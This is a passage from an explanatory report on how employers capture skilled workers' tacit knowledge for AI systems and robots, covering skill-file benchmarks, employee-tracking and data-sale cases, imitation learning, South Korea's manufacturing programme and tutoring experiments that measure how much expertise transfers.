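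How much such files help depends on who writes them. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks whose results a program could check. Skill files curated by people raised the agents' pass rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points in the three set-ups compared. When an agent wrote its own skill files and a fresh copy used them without having seen its reasoning, pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skill file.

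*FinSkillBench* (2026) reported a similar result for investment management. Agents nearly always loaded the procedures they had written for themselves, but these rarely made their answers more accurate. The curated files came with tested scripts and exact guidance on how to get the data. This suggests that an employer cannot simply ask a model to write down how a job is done, and that people who know the work can still improve on what the model writes.

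More recent results weaken that conclusion. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that starts with a generic skill file and improves it automatically. The method reached a pass rate of 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% with files curated by people and 45.5% with no skill file, although the human-curated files did better in some subject areas. An employer may eventually need much less from the expert where a program can check whether the work is right, but many of the decisions that make an expert valuable can't be checked this way, or only show their results months later.

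Putting everything a worker wrote into a skill file is unlikely to help. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, reports results from an earlier version of SkillsBench in which moderately long, focused files improved performance by 18.8 points and exhaustive documentation lowered it by 2.9. The survey's explanations for this are only hypotheses, but the difference suggests that somebody has to choose what is important enough to include.

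Anyone can correct a skill file by editing the text, but its instructions fail when a case the writer did not foresee arises or the workplace changes. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites tests on software projects that found limited gains, and sometimes worse results when the file conflicted with the rest of the project. Although skill files are easy to edit, they may not be maintained, and *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) examines how their faults persist over time. None of these benchmarks compares an agent with the person whose know-how is in the file, so a higher pass rate does not measure how much of that person's skill the employer has kept.

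An employer can also train the model itself on a worker's past decisions, such as a buyer's choices of supplier. The model can then pick up patterns that nobody has put into words, whereas retrieval and skill files can supply a pattern only if someone has described it.

A trained model is harder to correct, however. It absorbs the buyer's mistakes and outdated habits along with the skill, and no one can delete a single lesson from its weights as they would delete a passage of text. The usual remedy is more training with better examples, followed by tests to confirm that nothing else has got worse. A supplier fraud that the buyer saw only once may have almost no effect on weights adjusted to thousands of ordinary orders. In an unusual case, the model can give a confident answer in the buyer's style when the buyer would have phoned someone to check.

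Employers can combine these methods. For example, a skill file might contain the procedure and instructions on when the agent should search the worker's old cases, while a trained model handles routine classification. None of these methods recovers reasons that left no trace in the worker's records or actions, so the worker's files are most useful when someone can still interview the worker.

### The Baidu handover

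In May 2026 the Shanghai-based news site Sixth Tone reported that an engineer leaving the Chinese technology company Baidu had handed their job over to a bot. The handover took one week of work, and the engineer estimated that the bot could do 90% of the job.

The estimate deserves some weight because few people know a job better than the person who does it. It suggests that much of the work was repetitive or well documented, and that an engineer can quickly turn such work into something usable. A week is much less than the months a new employee might need to learn a technical job.

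Doing 90% of a job can mean handling 90% of the requests, the working time or the value to the company. An engineer might receive 100 requests a month, of which 90 are routine and take ten minutes each (15 hours in all) and ten take three hours each (30 hours). A bot that handled every routine request would cover 90% of the requests but only a third of the working time. Its share of the job's value might be smaller still if one of the difficult requests concerned a failure that could shut down a service.

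The engineer was also judging a bot built from what the engineer had thought to give it. The surgeons whom Sullivan and colleagues filmed left out about half the steps of a procedure they knew well, and an engineer who has forgotten to mention something is unlikely to allow for the gap in the estimate. A better test would give the bot real requests that had not been used to build it, and have other engineers grade its answers without knowing who or what had written them. The company would need to repeat the test as its software changed, because the engineer would no longer be there to update the bot.

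### colleague.skill and the practice it mocked

By the time of that report, Chinese office workers were already joking about this kind of handover. On 30 March 2026 a developer published colleague.skill on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't*, the pitch was deliberately provocative: give the program a departing colleague's records and get an AI version of the colleague. Global Neighbours reports that the developer, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, built it in four hours.

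The project was a working parody. Users could upload a colleague's emails, documents, screenshots and messages from Chinese workplace apps to create an agent that was supposed to write code as the colleague did and predict when the colleague would shift responsibility to others. The project description welcomed users to "cyber immortality". The World of Chinese's *Humans Distilled* (2026) reports that more than 6,600 GitHub users starred it within five days, and that spin-offs included ex.skill for former partners and boss.skill for managers. A popular joke was "My skill has been uploaded, and my desk has been cleared." Other developers responded with tools for hiding know-how.

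*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (2026), a technical paper that followed in May, describes a pipeline much like the one in Expert Mind, except that it produces a skill file. Programs collect and sort the person's traces, then extract evidence of what the person can do, how they think about problems and how they deal with others. The system writes this up as a package of instructions, which users can revise by recording corrections.

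People notice a stand-in's imitation of how someone deals with others much more easily than its imitation of their judgement. Former colleagues may trust a stand-in that jokes and complains like the person they knew, even if it makes poor decisions. Style is also hard to imitate. Developers built similar simulators of Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese education adviser who died in March 2026 and left many public interviews and writings. The World of Chinese reports that several of these developers put the resemblance at only 50% to 60%. This is the developers' own estimate, as the Baidu engineer's 90% was, but the two figures cannot be compared because this one measures likeness to a person instead of the share of a job.

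Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that a gaming company in Shandong province had built an AI worker from a former employee's chat logs, documents and work habits. Because she had already left, the company could say it was keeping knowledge it would otherwise have lost. But the AI worker also took over tasks that the company might have hired someone to do.

Other companies start while the worker is still employed. In a June cover story, Caixin Global (2026) described firms that want staff to turn their intuition and experience into prompts and workflows, so that the work can continue after they leave. Xu Kejia, a Stanford student, was an intern at a large Chinese technology company, supposedly to write animation scripts. Global Neighbours reports that her real task was to teach an AI system to write more like a human, which often took longer than writing the scripts herself. She thought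 that the people who trained the system might be the first to become obsolete. Her case is closer to replacing workers than to preserving their knowledge, because the company was not about to lose a veteran scriptwriter.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

The stand-ins in China used files that people had produced for other reasons. In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would record how they used their computers. Its software, part of the Model Capability Initiative, captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications and took occasional screenshots.

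Meta said it wanted to train AI agents to use computers more like people do. According to internal memos described by TechSpot, Meta's models struggled with simple actions such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Meta promised safeguards for sensitive content and said it would not use the data to evaluate staff. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when an employee asked about opting out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that this was impossible on a work laptop. Meta excluded its European staff, whom privacy and employment laws protect from such tracking.

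The same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people, starting on 20 May, and leave another 6,000 positions unfilled. It described the layoffs as a push for efficiency while planning to spend up to $135 billion that year on AI infrastructure. Many employees linked the layoffs to the programme, with some reason, because Bosworth had written of a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. But the recordings can hardly have made those 8,000 people replaceable, because Meta had only just announced the programme. It could affect jobs later if the agents learned to do office work well.

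Even then, Meta would not have built a stand-in for any particular employee. The recordings pool many people's behaviour, and they suit the parts of computer work that everyone does in much the same way. When a lawyer selects "Reject" from a menu for a contract, an agent can learn from the recording how to find and click that option. To learn when to reject a contract, the agent would also need the contract's text, the result and some indication of what worried the lawyer. A screenshot may capture the text, but the recording probably won't show the lawyer's concern. An employer who wanted to preserve one lawyer's judgement would learn more from a few interviews about difficult contracts.

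More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to end the programme. In June Meta let employees pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time while handling sensitive material, which opponents considered inadequate. Later that month, Washenko reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026) that Meta had halted the collection after leaving sensitive data, including private conversations, open to the whole company. A Meta engineer had discovered the problem.

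In mid-September the programme was still suspended. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta had not cancelled it permanently but had indicated that taking part would be voluntary if it returned. Meta had not explained what it did with the data already collected or whether it had trained any model on them.

### The sale of Spirit Airlines' internal records

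An AI developer can also buy the work records of a company whose staff have all left. Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier, stopped flying in May 2026, and its bankruptcy lawyers auctioned its internal records. Google won with a bid of $10 million. Mercor, an AI company with a hiring platform, came second with $7.5 million, according to Bomey (2026), in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*. The sale covered about 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, project documents, audits, presentations and financial databases, but not passenger profiles. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites a court filing from November that gives much higher figures of about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items.

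The flight attendants' union objected to the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google, and 121 federal lawmakers criticised it. Google then agreed to exclude health data, drug and alcohol test results, identity documents, and safety and disciplinary records. It also promised not to try to identify anyone, and accepted an independent review of the data after a third party had removed personal details. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November. Federal bankruptcy judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

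Spirit had stopped operating, so it no longer needed to preserve the know-how, and its former employees had already lost their jobs. Google said it would use the records to improve its products and AI models, so any effect on employment would fall on people who do similar office work elsewhere. Based on the August count, the price was less than two cents per email or message. This price for bulk training material doesn't show what one experienced dispatcher's or mechanic's judgement was worth to the airline.

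Privacy protections may also make the records less instructive. Experts quoted in Law360's *Spirit's Ch. 11 Sale Offers AI New Data, With Privacy Concerns* questioned how useful the data would be if the cleaning removed too much. A thread about a delayed aircraft is harder to follow if names are removed without consistent job labels to replace them, because the reader may be unable to tell the mechanic's messages from the scheduler's. The excluded safety records might have contained some of the best examples of how experienced staff handled rare and dangerous events, but they were also among the records employees had most reason to protect.

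Smaller companies have been selling their records too. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps failed start-ups wind down, began brokering data sales in April 2026 and has since handled more than 150, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder received about $25,000 for his code and expected roughly $15,000 more for the company's messages and documents. Surge AI, one of the buyers, uses such records to build simulated workplaces where AI agents practise tasks. Nick Heiner, who leads that work, said one company's chat history could be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined if the conversations had enough variety and depth. Buyers are still guessing what the records are worth, because no company has published a test that compares training on real workplace records with the alternatives.

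## Recording manual and factory skill

Manual work leaves fewer emails and documents than office work, so employers who want a record of it usually have to measure the work itself. In the 1940s, American engineers built machine tools that recorded a skilled machinist's movements on tape and repeated them. Employers now use cameras, sensors and robots for the same purpose, and South Korea is paying for 30 such projects at once.

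### Record-playback machine tools

A machine tool, such as a lathe or milling machine, cuts metal to shape. The machinist controlled it with cranks, levers and handles, and followed the cut by eye, ear and touch. Car makers could afford automatic equipment that did a single job all day, but machine tools mostly produced small batches of different parts. An automatic version had to switch easily between parts, so engineers wanted to store the instructions for each part on a tape. Making a machine follow a tape was fairly simple after wartime work on aiming guns, but getting the instructions onto the tape was much harder.

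In 1946 and 1947, General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed a system that became known as record-playback. A machinist cut the first part in the usual way while the system recorded the machine's motions on magnetic tape. When someone played the tape back, the machine repeated the motions and cut an identical part. The historian David Noble interviewed engineers from General Electric and Gisholt. His *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979) describes the system as "a multiplier of skill", because the know-how on every tape still came from a machinist. Kurt Vonnegut, then a publicist at General Electric, saw the record-playback lathe and put it in his novel *Player Piano*.

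Each tape recorded a single job but not the skill the machinist used to do it. If the machinist had slowed the cut for a hard spot in one piece of metal, the machine would slow at the same place on every later piece and run at full speed into hard spots anywhere else. Playback therefore needed consistent metal and sharp tools, and the company still needed a machinist to record each new part.

Even so, an employer could use the tapes to replace people. Harry Palmer, a manager at General Electric, hoped the tapes would multiply the work of a few outstanding machinists and let the company hire fewer others.

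### Why manufacturers chose numerical control

Manufacturers soon dropped record-playback in favour of numerical control, which starts from the engineering drawing. Programmers describe the part mathematically, work out the path of the cutting tool along up to five axes, and break that path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. John Parsons, whose company made helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated the first machine in 1952.

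Numerical control did not require anyone to cut a first part by hand, and Noble argues that managers preferred it for that reason. In 1946, General Electric had the largest strike in its history, partly over the use of less skilled workers in machinists' jobs. According to teaching notes on Noble's essay, the company's managers saw record-playback as defective because it still required machinists. In his later book, *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble argues that companies rejected equally promising methods because they left skilled workers in control of production.

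The main objection is that numerical control may have been more useful. The obituary *David F. Noble* (2011) reports that the historian Merritt Roe Smith, who admired the book, criticised it for disregarding economic explanations. Another historian, David Brody, accused Noble of dogmatism. There is also a technical argument that record-playback would have worked poorly for the complicated aircraft parts the Air Force wanted, because a machinist can hardly steer five axes at once by hand.

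B. Kuttner, who ran a company in the field, objected in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that small workshops had taken up numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. He said he had never seen the switch succeed without an experienced machinist in charge, and called the result "the opposite of deskilling". The journalist James Fallows replied that Kuttner was wrong about who owned the machines. In 1983, plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment. But Fallows also doubted Noble's suggestion that automation almost inevitably deskills workers.

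Air Force funding makes both explanations harder to test. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and paid to install more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories. Because the contractors were not spending their own money, their use of the machines does not prove that the method was cheaper. It also does not prove that they wanted to weaken machinists, since the Air Force mainly wanted better aircraft. Managers could easily have had both motives.

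Numerical control still required tacit knowledge. Few of the MIT engineers had worked as machinists, and according to Noble they expected to reproduce a machinist's skill without much trouble. They soon found that preparing the tapes was the main obstacle. Somebody had to know how fast a cutter could go before it chattered or broke, though that person might now be a programmer in an office.

### Cameras, sensors and remote operation

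In the simplest modern method, a worker does the job in front of a camera, or wearing one, and explains each action. The trade magazine Food Industry Executive describes retrieval systems that hold such videos alongside maintenance logs and shift notes. These systems can match images and sounds as well as words, so a video of a veteran pointing at a badly formed seal may be more useful than a written description of the seal.

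The worker may leave as much out of the commentary as the filmed surgeons did, but the video will show some of what is missing.

Few factories have published results from such systems. The magazine mentions OAK, a 2025 research prototype that stores departing operators' expertise and was built for quality control in high-precision manufacturing. The magazine found hardly any named food plants with a working system, and it advises buyers to ask the seller to name one.

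Sensors give more exact measurements than video. Devices on the worker's arms or the tool record position, angle and speed, and force sensors record how hard the tool presses. In November 2026 a research centre for small and medium-sized shipyards opened in south-eastern South Korea. The centre collects motion and angle data from welding and painting so that robots can take over both jobs, according to *고령화·구인난 중소 조선업, AI·로봇 자동화로 돌파구* (Choi Hyeok-gyu, 2026). The remaining problems are that conditions differ from yard to yard and that the equipment is not yet ready for general sale.

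A record of the torch's angle and speed may be enough for a robot to weld a straight joint between two standard plates. On an uneven joint, a good welder watches the pool of molten metal and slows down where the gap widens. The robot can learn this only if the recording includes the pool and the gap as well as the movement.

The shipyard project combines preserving skills with replacing workers. South Korean shipyards have full order books for about three years, but their workforce has fallen by 44% in a decade. *South Korea's shipyards are booming. But where are the workers?* (Teo, 2026) reports an estimated shortage of 10,000 to 13,000 workers. Robots would therefore do a lot of work that the yards cannot find people to do, and painters would not have to crouch inside cramped steel structures. But the head of one local company told Choi that skilled workers were also leaving for semiconductor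 plants. Those workers had not retired, and better pay or conditions might have kept some of them.

In a third method, the skilled worker operates a robot remotely and the system records the robot's movements. This avoids the problem that a robot arm cannot exactly copy recorded human movements because its joints differ from those of a human arm. The Japanese manufacturer Kawasaki Heavy Industries announced such a system, named Successor, in 2017. It learns from the robot's movements as an experienced worker guides it through jobs that are hard to automate. Kawasaki promoted Successor as a way to pass skill on to younger workers as well as to robots, but a company announcement is not evidence of how close either comes to the expert's skill.

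Workers lose some of the feel of the job when they operate equipment remotely. A grinder who judges a surface by the vibration in her hands may do worse with a controller, and the system then learns from the worse performance.

### Imitation learning and how its errors accumulate

Record-playback repeated movements whatever was happening around the machine. Imitation learning, also known as learning from demonstration, trains a system to do what an expert did in a similar situation. The training data are pairs, each consisting of a situation (such as a camera image and a force reading) and the action the expert took. The developers adjust the system to make its own actions as close as possible to the expert's, for example by minimising

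Σ (π(sᵢ) − aᵢ)²

Here sᵢ is a recorded situation, aᵢ is what the expert did in it, and π(sᵢ) is what the system would do. The sum covers all recorded pairs. Unlike a tape, a trained system can respond to a new joint that resembles those in the recordings.

A robot that learns from recordings of an expert can struggle to recover from small mistakes. Suppose it is learning to weld a seam from an expert who always kept the torch within a millimetre of it. If the robot drifts two millimetres to one side, it has no recorded example of how to get back, so its next movement is more likely to be wrong and may take the torch further away.

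Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of straying at each movement. If it recovers immediately, only that movement is wrong, but if it never recovers, every movement after the mistake is wrong too.

| Movements in the weld | Chance of no mistake | Average number wrong, if the robot recovers at once | Average number wrong, if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5 | 10.9 |
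| 100 | 37% | 1.0 | 37.2 |

Both robots copy the expert correctly 99% of the time while they are on course, but over 100 movements one makes 37 times as many errors as the other. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that, in the worst case, an imitator's extra errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. A high score on the expert's recordings is therefore poor evidence that a robot can finish a long job. Real robots usually fall between the two, and a mechanical guide or a seam-tracking sensor can bring them back on course.

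One remedy is to let the robot try the task and have the expert indicate what it should have done wherever it went wrong. The developers add these corrections to the training data and repeat the process. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published such a method, called DAgger, in 2011. The corrections teach the robot how to recover from mistakes, which a perfect demonstration doesn't show, but the expert has to be available after the robot has started to learn. An employer who films a welder during her last week and trains the robot after she leaves can no longer ask her for corrections.

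Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested a related approach in *Precise and dexterous robotic manipulation via human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning* (2025). People demonstrated each task and took over when the robot needed correcting. The robot also practised by trial and error, using a signal that indicated success. The tasks included plugging a memory module into a circuit board and fitting a timing belt. The robots achieved near-perfect success after one to two and a half hours of training. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained with earlier methods, including imitation learning, and worked 1.8 times as fast.

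This is a strong result for assembly, but some of the skill came from the robots' own practice, so it does not show how much they learned from the demonstrations alone. The tasks also suited practice because the robot could easily try again and a camera could check whether the part was in place. A weld may look sound but have a crack inside, so checking a welding robot's attempts might require X-rays or destructive tests.

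### What cameras and sensors miss

A skilled worker may use several senses to find the cause of a dent in a pressed metal part, while a camera pointed at the part would record only the dent. Kim Seon-deok (2026), in *숙련공의 손길 AI로 데이터화… 명장의 '감(感)' 다 살렸어*, describes how master press operators respond to a tiny mark on the surface. Instead of rejecting the part straight away, they work out where the problem started by considering how worn the die is, whether the metal was lying properly in the press, and whether the machine's faint vibration sounds right.

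Missing information can make an AI system behave in a way that no expert would. Suppose an operator leaves a press's speed unchanged when it sounds normal and cuts the speed by 40% when it rattles. If the recordings have no sound, the system cannot distinguish the two situations. A system trained with the formula above would settle on the average of the operator's responses, however many of these recordings it had. If the press rattled half the time, the system would cut the speed by 20% in every case, which is too much for a normal press and too little for a failing one.

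Food Industry Executive points out that a system can use the sound of a failing bearing only if somebody has recorded it and labelled what it means. Bearings seldom fail, so a plant may have years of ordinary noise but only a few recordings of failures, most of them unlabelled. The expert may be the only person who can identify them.

Touch is harder to record than sound, and smell is harder still. A force sensor on a grinder measures how hard the worker presses, but a fingertip also senses texture, warmth and slip. A machinist may smell overheated cutting fluid before any smoke appears, whereas a gas sensor responds only to the substances it was built to detect. Employers can sometimes measure a different sign of the same fault. A thermometer near the cutter might detect overheating even before the machinist smells it, but an engineer has to know what the smell indicates before choosing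 where to put the thermometer.

Inspection is difficult for general-purpose AI models, even though vision seems the easiest sense to replace. In *MMAD* (2025), Xi Jiang and colleagues tested models that accept both text and images on nearly 40,000 questions about 8,366 pictures of industrial products. The questions were about matters such as whether an object had a defect, what kind it was and where. The best model, GPT-4o, answered 74.9% correctly on average, which the researchers considered far short of what industry needs. Newer models are much more capable, so that score is out of date, but the reasons for the difficulty remain. A scratch may occupy a few dozen pixels in an image of several million. Deciding whether it counts as a defect requires knowing what the part is for and how much variation the customer accepts. Human inspectors also tilt a part until the light catches a dent,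 while a fixed camera records the part from only one angle.

Factories also change after the recording is made. Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *공장이 원하는 AI 따로 있다…산업 특화 AI 경쟁 본격화* that manufacturers say their AI systems perform worse when the production process changes, and that they lack specialists to fix this. A new alloy or supplier can present an inspection system with situations that its examples did not cover, as a two-millimetre drift does to the welding robot. An experienced worker would also be new to the alloy, but could cut a test piece and adjust.

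### South Korea's national programme

On 28 April 2026, South Korea's trade and industry ministry announced a programme to develop AI models from the tacit knowledge of skilled manufacturing workers. A supplementary budget provided 48 billion won (about $31 million) for 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Connecting Master Craftsmanship with AI* reports that this would pay for 30 projects at 1.6 billion won each.

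Manufacturers had to apply jointly with AI companies by 11 May, less than two weeks after the announcement. The projects run from June 2026 to February 2027. The money covers collecting the data, developing the model, consulting and installing equipment. The ministry favoured industries with dangerous or difficult processes and acute labour shortages, and promised to give successful participants preference in larger projects later.

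The programme's stated aim is to preserve expertise passed from one generation to the next. The ministry argued that skilled workers were retiring faster and that this expertise could disappear. It also promised to consult labour organisations, though Korean unions have objected to the programme.

Nine months is a short time for a project team to agree on a process, install sensors, record experts, label the data, train a model and test it on the factory floor. Some faults occur once a year or less, so many projects will end without recording one of them. The schedule suits frequent tasks and companies that already have good records, which may not be where knowledge is most at risk of being lost.

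In June the government presented a wider strategy for AI in manufacturing. It includes a national data library that would combine production data with skilled workers' knowledge of early signs of equipment failure, sequences of work that reduce defects, and criteria for fine-tuning each stage of a process. *S. Korea to build national AI library from master craftsmen's know-how* (Hong, 2026) reports that the government and private companies are to invest 20 trillion won (about $13 billion) in the strategy by 2030. The target of more than 100 trillion won in economic value is not a forecast based on results.

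A shared library would help small manufacturers most, because few of them have enough data or staff to train a model alone. But the data would also reveal how each company runs its machines and controls quality. The government plans to standardise and encrypt the data and remove identifying details. As with Spirit Airlines' records, this cleaning could make the data less useful. For example, the right pressure for a press depends on the machine, the die and the material, and a company may consider those details secret.

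The strategy also aims to automate manufacturing as well as preserve skills. The government wants to start with small models for particular processes and move on to AI agents that can run a whole factory, and it supports developing humanoid robots for manufacturing. Data from a retiring press operator could therefore help train a new worker in 2027 and, some years later, a robot that replaces that worker.

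### The refinery project and the first results

One of the 30 projects concerns oil refining and petrochemicals. Lee (2026), in *크라우드웍스, 제조 명장 노하우 'AI 데이터'로 전환*, reports that the AI company Enhans leads it and CrowdWorks prepares the data. They intend to build a model that guides plant workers' decisions using an ontology, a structured map of equipment, materials, faults and actions and how they are related. For example, the map could link a pump to its strainer, and a blocked strainer to an unsteady flow.

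CrowdWorks will use its software to convert work procedures, maintenance manuals, drawings and data sheets into text that an AI system can learn from. The software also has to interpret tables, images, performance curves, graphs and formulas. The company plans capacity for up to 7.5 million pages during the project.

Nearly all of this material is explicit knowledge. Collecting it may be very useful to a new operator who cannot find the right manual at night, but for anything unwritten, the project depends on what Enhans can get from the experienced workers.

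The volume also makes checking difficult. At one minute per page, 7.5 million pages would take one person 125,000 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work. People can check only a sample, and they could easily miss a misread decimal point on a performance curve. The experts' time is probably better spent on the few procedures where a mistake would be dangerous.

The earliest published figures concern spending. In September, Edaily's *'제조 M.AX' 암묵지 AI사업, 집행액 60%가 인건비에 쏠렸다* (2026) reported that 60% of the money spent had gone on labour costs, and that critics thought the programme was paying researchers' wages at the expense of research results. Interviewing experts and labelling recordings take a lot of time, and the projects were less than four months old, so the share is not alarming in itself. It would be more informative to know how many hours the skilled workers had contributed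 and whether anyone had tested a model on faults absent from its training data.

Lee reports that the ministry intends to raise the budget for this work to 290 billion won in 2027, about six times the 2026 figure. In August it was collecting proposals for the technology to develop next. On the form, *제조암묵지활용AI솔루션개발 R&D 수요조사서* (2026), applicants state whether they employ master craftsmen, in what field and how many. The first 30 projects are due to end in February 2027, so the ministry will have to choose some of its priorities before it can compare the resulting models with the workers who supplied the data.

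## How much know-how reaches the replacement

An employer who has recorded a retiring worker's know-how still has to find out whether anyone works better because of it. The transfer share puts a number on this. It is the part of the performance gap between expert and novice that the replacement closes by using the extracted knowledge:

transfer share = (novice with the knowledge − novice without it) / (expert − novice without it)

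Suppose the chemical plant tests its operators on 100 simulated faults before Ruth retires. Ruth diagnoses 90 correctly. New operators diagnose 40 on average, or 60 if they have studied the record of her interviews. The record adds 20 correct diagnoses out of a possible 50, so the transfer share is 40%. A share of 100% would mean that new operators with the record did as well as Ruth, and a negative share would mean that they did worse than those without it.

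The plant needs two groups of new operators because people improve with practice. If it tested only one group before they saw the record and again three months later, it would credit the record with everything they had learned on the job. The result also depends on what the test measures. A record may help operators work faster but no more accurately, so its transfer share would be high for speed and zero for accuracy.

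### Percentages that do not measure transfer

The Baidu engineer's estimate that a bot could do 90% of the job does not show how much of the engineer's skill the company has kept, because it does not account for what a novice could do without that skill. Suppose the engineer can handle all 100 requests in a month and the bot can handle 90. If a new employee with the ordinary manuals could handle 80, the engineer's know-how has closed half the gap between the new employee and the engineer. If the new employee could handle 90, it has closed none of the gap. The 90% figure may still matter more to an employer deciding whether to fill the post.

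Consultants and software sellers also commonly say that a large share of a company's knowledge, often 80%, is undocumented. Knowledge has no agreed unit, so it is hard to see how anyone could check such a figure. It also describes how much knowledge is unwritten, not how much difference that knowledge makes. Ruth's undocumented knowledge includes both where she keeps the spare gaskets and how to tell a blocked strainer from a bad sensor. A plant could write down nearly everything she knows and still have a low transfer share if it left out how to diagnose the strainer or if nobody read the document.

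### Guidance inferred from what experts did

The most direct test of extracted know-how on novices comes from online maths tutoring. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared guidance that experts stated in interviews with guidance that a language model inferred from the experts' behaviour.

The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 short conversations in which a pupil made a mistake. Each came with the reply a novice tutor had sent and the reply an expert maths teacher would have given. The researchers asked the model to work out how the experts decided what to write and to set this out as steps. It listed eight, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. The expert-stated guidance was a three-step framework from an earlier project, in which researchers interviewed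 four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis.

Cho and colleagues then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths and randomly assigned each person one kind of guidance or none. Everyone saw three examples of expert replies, then wrote their own replies to five pupils' mistakes. Between 85 and 99 people in each group completed the task properly. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers averaged the two scores. The gap in the table is the expert's score minus the novice's for the same mistake, and the last column applies the transfer share formula to those gaps.

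| Guidance given to novices | Gap to experts, in points | 95% confidence interval | Transfer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.13 to 1.56 | – |
| Written by GPT-4o with no conversations to learn from | 0.48 | −0.24 to 1.21 | 43% |
| Inferred from the conversations, but limited to three steps | 0.46 | −0.25 to 1.18 | 45% |
| Stated by experts in interviews | 0.43 | −0.28 to 1.13 | 49% |
| Inferred from the conversations, with no limit on steps | −0.09 | −0.78 to 0.61 | 110% |

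Novices who used the unrestricted inferred guidance scored slightly higher than the experts. The confidence interval runs from 0.6 points below the experts to 0.8 points above them, so the result does not establish that the two groups were equal. The evidence that this guidance worked better than the experts' own account is stronger, because the difference was 0.52 points and chance alone would rarely produce one that large.

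GPT-4o wrote the guidance in the second row (43%) from its general training, without seeing any of the experts' replies, and it helped novices about as much as the interviews did. This matters to anyone planning a programme of interviews, because an employer can get such guidance in a minute. If the baseline is novices who already have it, the experts' stated knowledge closes only 11% of the remaining gap, an effect too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero.

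### Tone and teaching skill

The inferred guidance outscored the expert-stated guidance mainly on tone. It scored 0.82 points higher for caring, which accounts for about four-fifths of its overall lead when caring and usefulness are weighted equally. The difference in usefulness was small enough to be due to chance. The inferred list included instructions for novices to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement. In the experts' framework, encouragement was one of about ten strategies to choose from.

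Cho and colleagues take the result as support for Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell. However, what the experts in the earlier project left out looks more like Collins's relational tacit knowledge, which an interviewer could have obtained with another question. An expert teacher can surely say "praise the effort first", but these experts were helping researchers model how tutors make decisions, not writing tips for beginners. The two kinds of guidance also differed in form, and a novice can follow a script more easily than a menu of options.

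The scoring adds to the doubt about usefulness. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 sample replies, and their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which is closer to what people mean by teaching skill. Another company's model, Grok, scored the novices' replies with similar results, so the pattern does not depend on GPT-4o marking work done under its own guidance. The ratings could not show whether pupils learned anything, because no pupil received the replies.

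In a companion test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. It scored within 0.05 points of the expert teachers without guidance and 0.68 points above them with the inferred guidance. Either an employer who needs only short written replies could do without the novice, or the scoring favours the kind of reply that GPT-4o writes.

In the same test, replies based on the inferred guidance scored 0.4 and 0.6 points higher for usefulness than replies based on two sets of general tips on correcting students, taken from two university web pages. This is some evidence that the model had extracted more than politeness, although the general tips worked about as well overall. With a much weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, the main result was reversed, and the expert-stated guidance did better than the inferred guidance. Models available in late 2026 are far stronger than both GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, so an employer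 repeating the exercise would probably get better guidance. The employer would still need several dozen examples of expert replies, since quality was unstable when GPT-4o had only a few.

### Expert reasoning in live lessons

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, also tried the interview-based knowledge with real pupils. They built an AI assistant from the reasoning that experienced teachers had spoken aloud while dealing with pupils' mistakes. A tutor in a text-based lesson could press a button to see three suggested replies, then edit one, ask for more or ignore them all.

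The trial ran in a school district in the southern United States in spring 2024. Wang and colleagues randomly gave the assistant to about half of 783 tutors, who taught 1,013 pupils over seven weeks. Pupils had to pass a short test at the end of each lesson before moving on. The pass rate was 62% with ordinary tutors and 66% with tutors who had the assistant. For the lowest-rated tutors, it was 56% without the assistant and 65% with it, which matched or exceeded the rate for higher-rated tutors without it. Relative to those higher-rated tutors, the transfer share was therefore about 100%, but the trial did not compare tutors with the experts whose reasoning went into the assistant.

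Tutors with the assistant were about 10% more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking and less likely to offer general encouragement. Wang and colleagues classify remarks such as "That's a good try!" as a low-quality strategy. In Cho's experiment, about 60% of replies written with the best guidance began with such a remark. The two studies do not contradict each other, because a good reply can contain both praise and a question. However, a high score for caring is weak evidence that a pupil would learn more.

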